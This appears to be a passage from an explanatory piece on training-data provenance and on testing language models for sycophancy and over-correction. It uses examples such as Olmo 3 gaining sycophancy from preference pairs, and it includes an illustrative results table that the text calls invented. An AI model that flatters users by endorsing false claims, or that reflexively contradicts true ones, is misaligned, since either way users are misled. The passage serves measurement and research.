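Keeping a fixed share of human data becomes more expensive as the amount of generated data grows. If a developer adds a million generated dialogues a year and wants half the data to be human, it also needs a million human dialogues a year. It can reach the same proportion by using fewer generated dialogues or giving them less weight in training.

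### Recording where the data came from

A developer can't maintain a proportion of human text in its training data without knowing which text is human. When it generates dialogues itself, it can label them as synthetic and record the model, the prompt and which speakers the model wrote. Web pages are harder to label afterwards, and estimates of how much of the web is AI-written vary widely with the detection method.

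Useful records also include what the developer discarded. If a filter kept 900 scenes in which the customer accepted and 600 in which the customer argued, the developer can't tell whether it favoured acceptance without knowing how many of each went in. If 1,000 of each went in, the filter multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.5, but if 900 and 600 went in, it removed nothing and left the odds unchanged.

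Records for preference data should identify the source of both responses in each pair. The sycophancy that Olmo 3 gained from preference training came largely from the contrast between two models' answers, and searching the text didn't reveal it. If the sources were recorded, a developer could leave out the pairs from one combination of models, retrain a small student model, and see whether sycophancy fell.

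### Testing for too much disagreement

A model also fails when it disagrees with true statements. If a receipt allows returns for thirty days and the user says so, a chatbot that replies "Actually, you may want to check that" is unhelpful, even if it resists false claims well. Most sycophancy tests would not detect this failure because the user in them is always wrong.

Wei and colleagues' training examples suggest a better test. Researchers can take questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion, and pair each with a true claim and a false one. The false claim should be close to correct, such as 49 + 48 = 96, so that the model can't reject it just because it looks absurd. For each claim, a user asserts it, denies it or gives no view, which produces six versions of every question.

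The versions in which the user asserts something give two rates, $F$, how often the model endorses false claims, and $T$, how often it endorses true ones. Some invented results show why both are needed.

| Model | Endorses false claims ($F$) | Endorses true claims ($T$) | $T - F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 30% | 98% | 68 points |
| Remedy A | 10% | 97% | 87 points |
| Remedy B | 8% | 80% | 72 points |
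| Contradicts everyone | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The model that contradicts everyone ranks best of the four on $F$ alone, followed by remedy B, but remedy A is much better at telling true claims from false ones. The versions in which the user denies the claim reveal a different fault, in which the model has learned to say "no" to every claim regardless of what the user thinks. Such a model would correctly reject false claims but also agree with users who deny true ones.

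Researchers should run the test before applying a correction, so that they don't blame the correction for errors the model already made. In Fein and colleagues' study, unedited reward models preferred the correct answer between 60% and 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, on questions the models could already answer.

The test should also cover how the model responds when a user disputes its answer. The researchers write the assistant's first answer, making it correct in half of the conversations and wrong in the other half, and the user then objects. A good model keeps the correct answers and gives up the wrong ones. The wrong answers are needed because an overcorrected model keeps every answer, so it would pass a test that included only correct ones.

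Overcorrection may start small, so the test needs enough questions to detect it. A fall in $T$ from 98% to 93% could easily be chance with 100 questions per model, but probably not with 400. The researchers should also repeat the test after every round, because small falls can add up. If a badly aimed penalty halves the odds that a model endorses true claims each round, $T$ falls from 98% to 96.1% after the first round and to 75.4% after the fourth.
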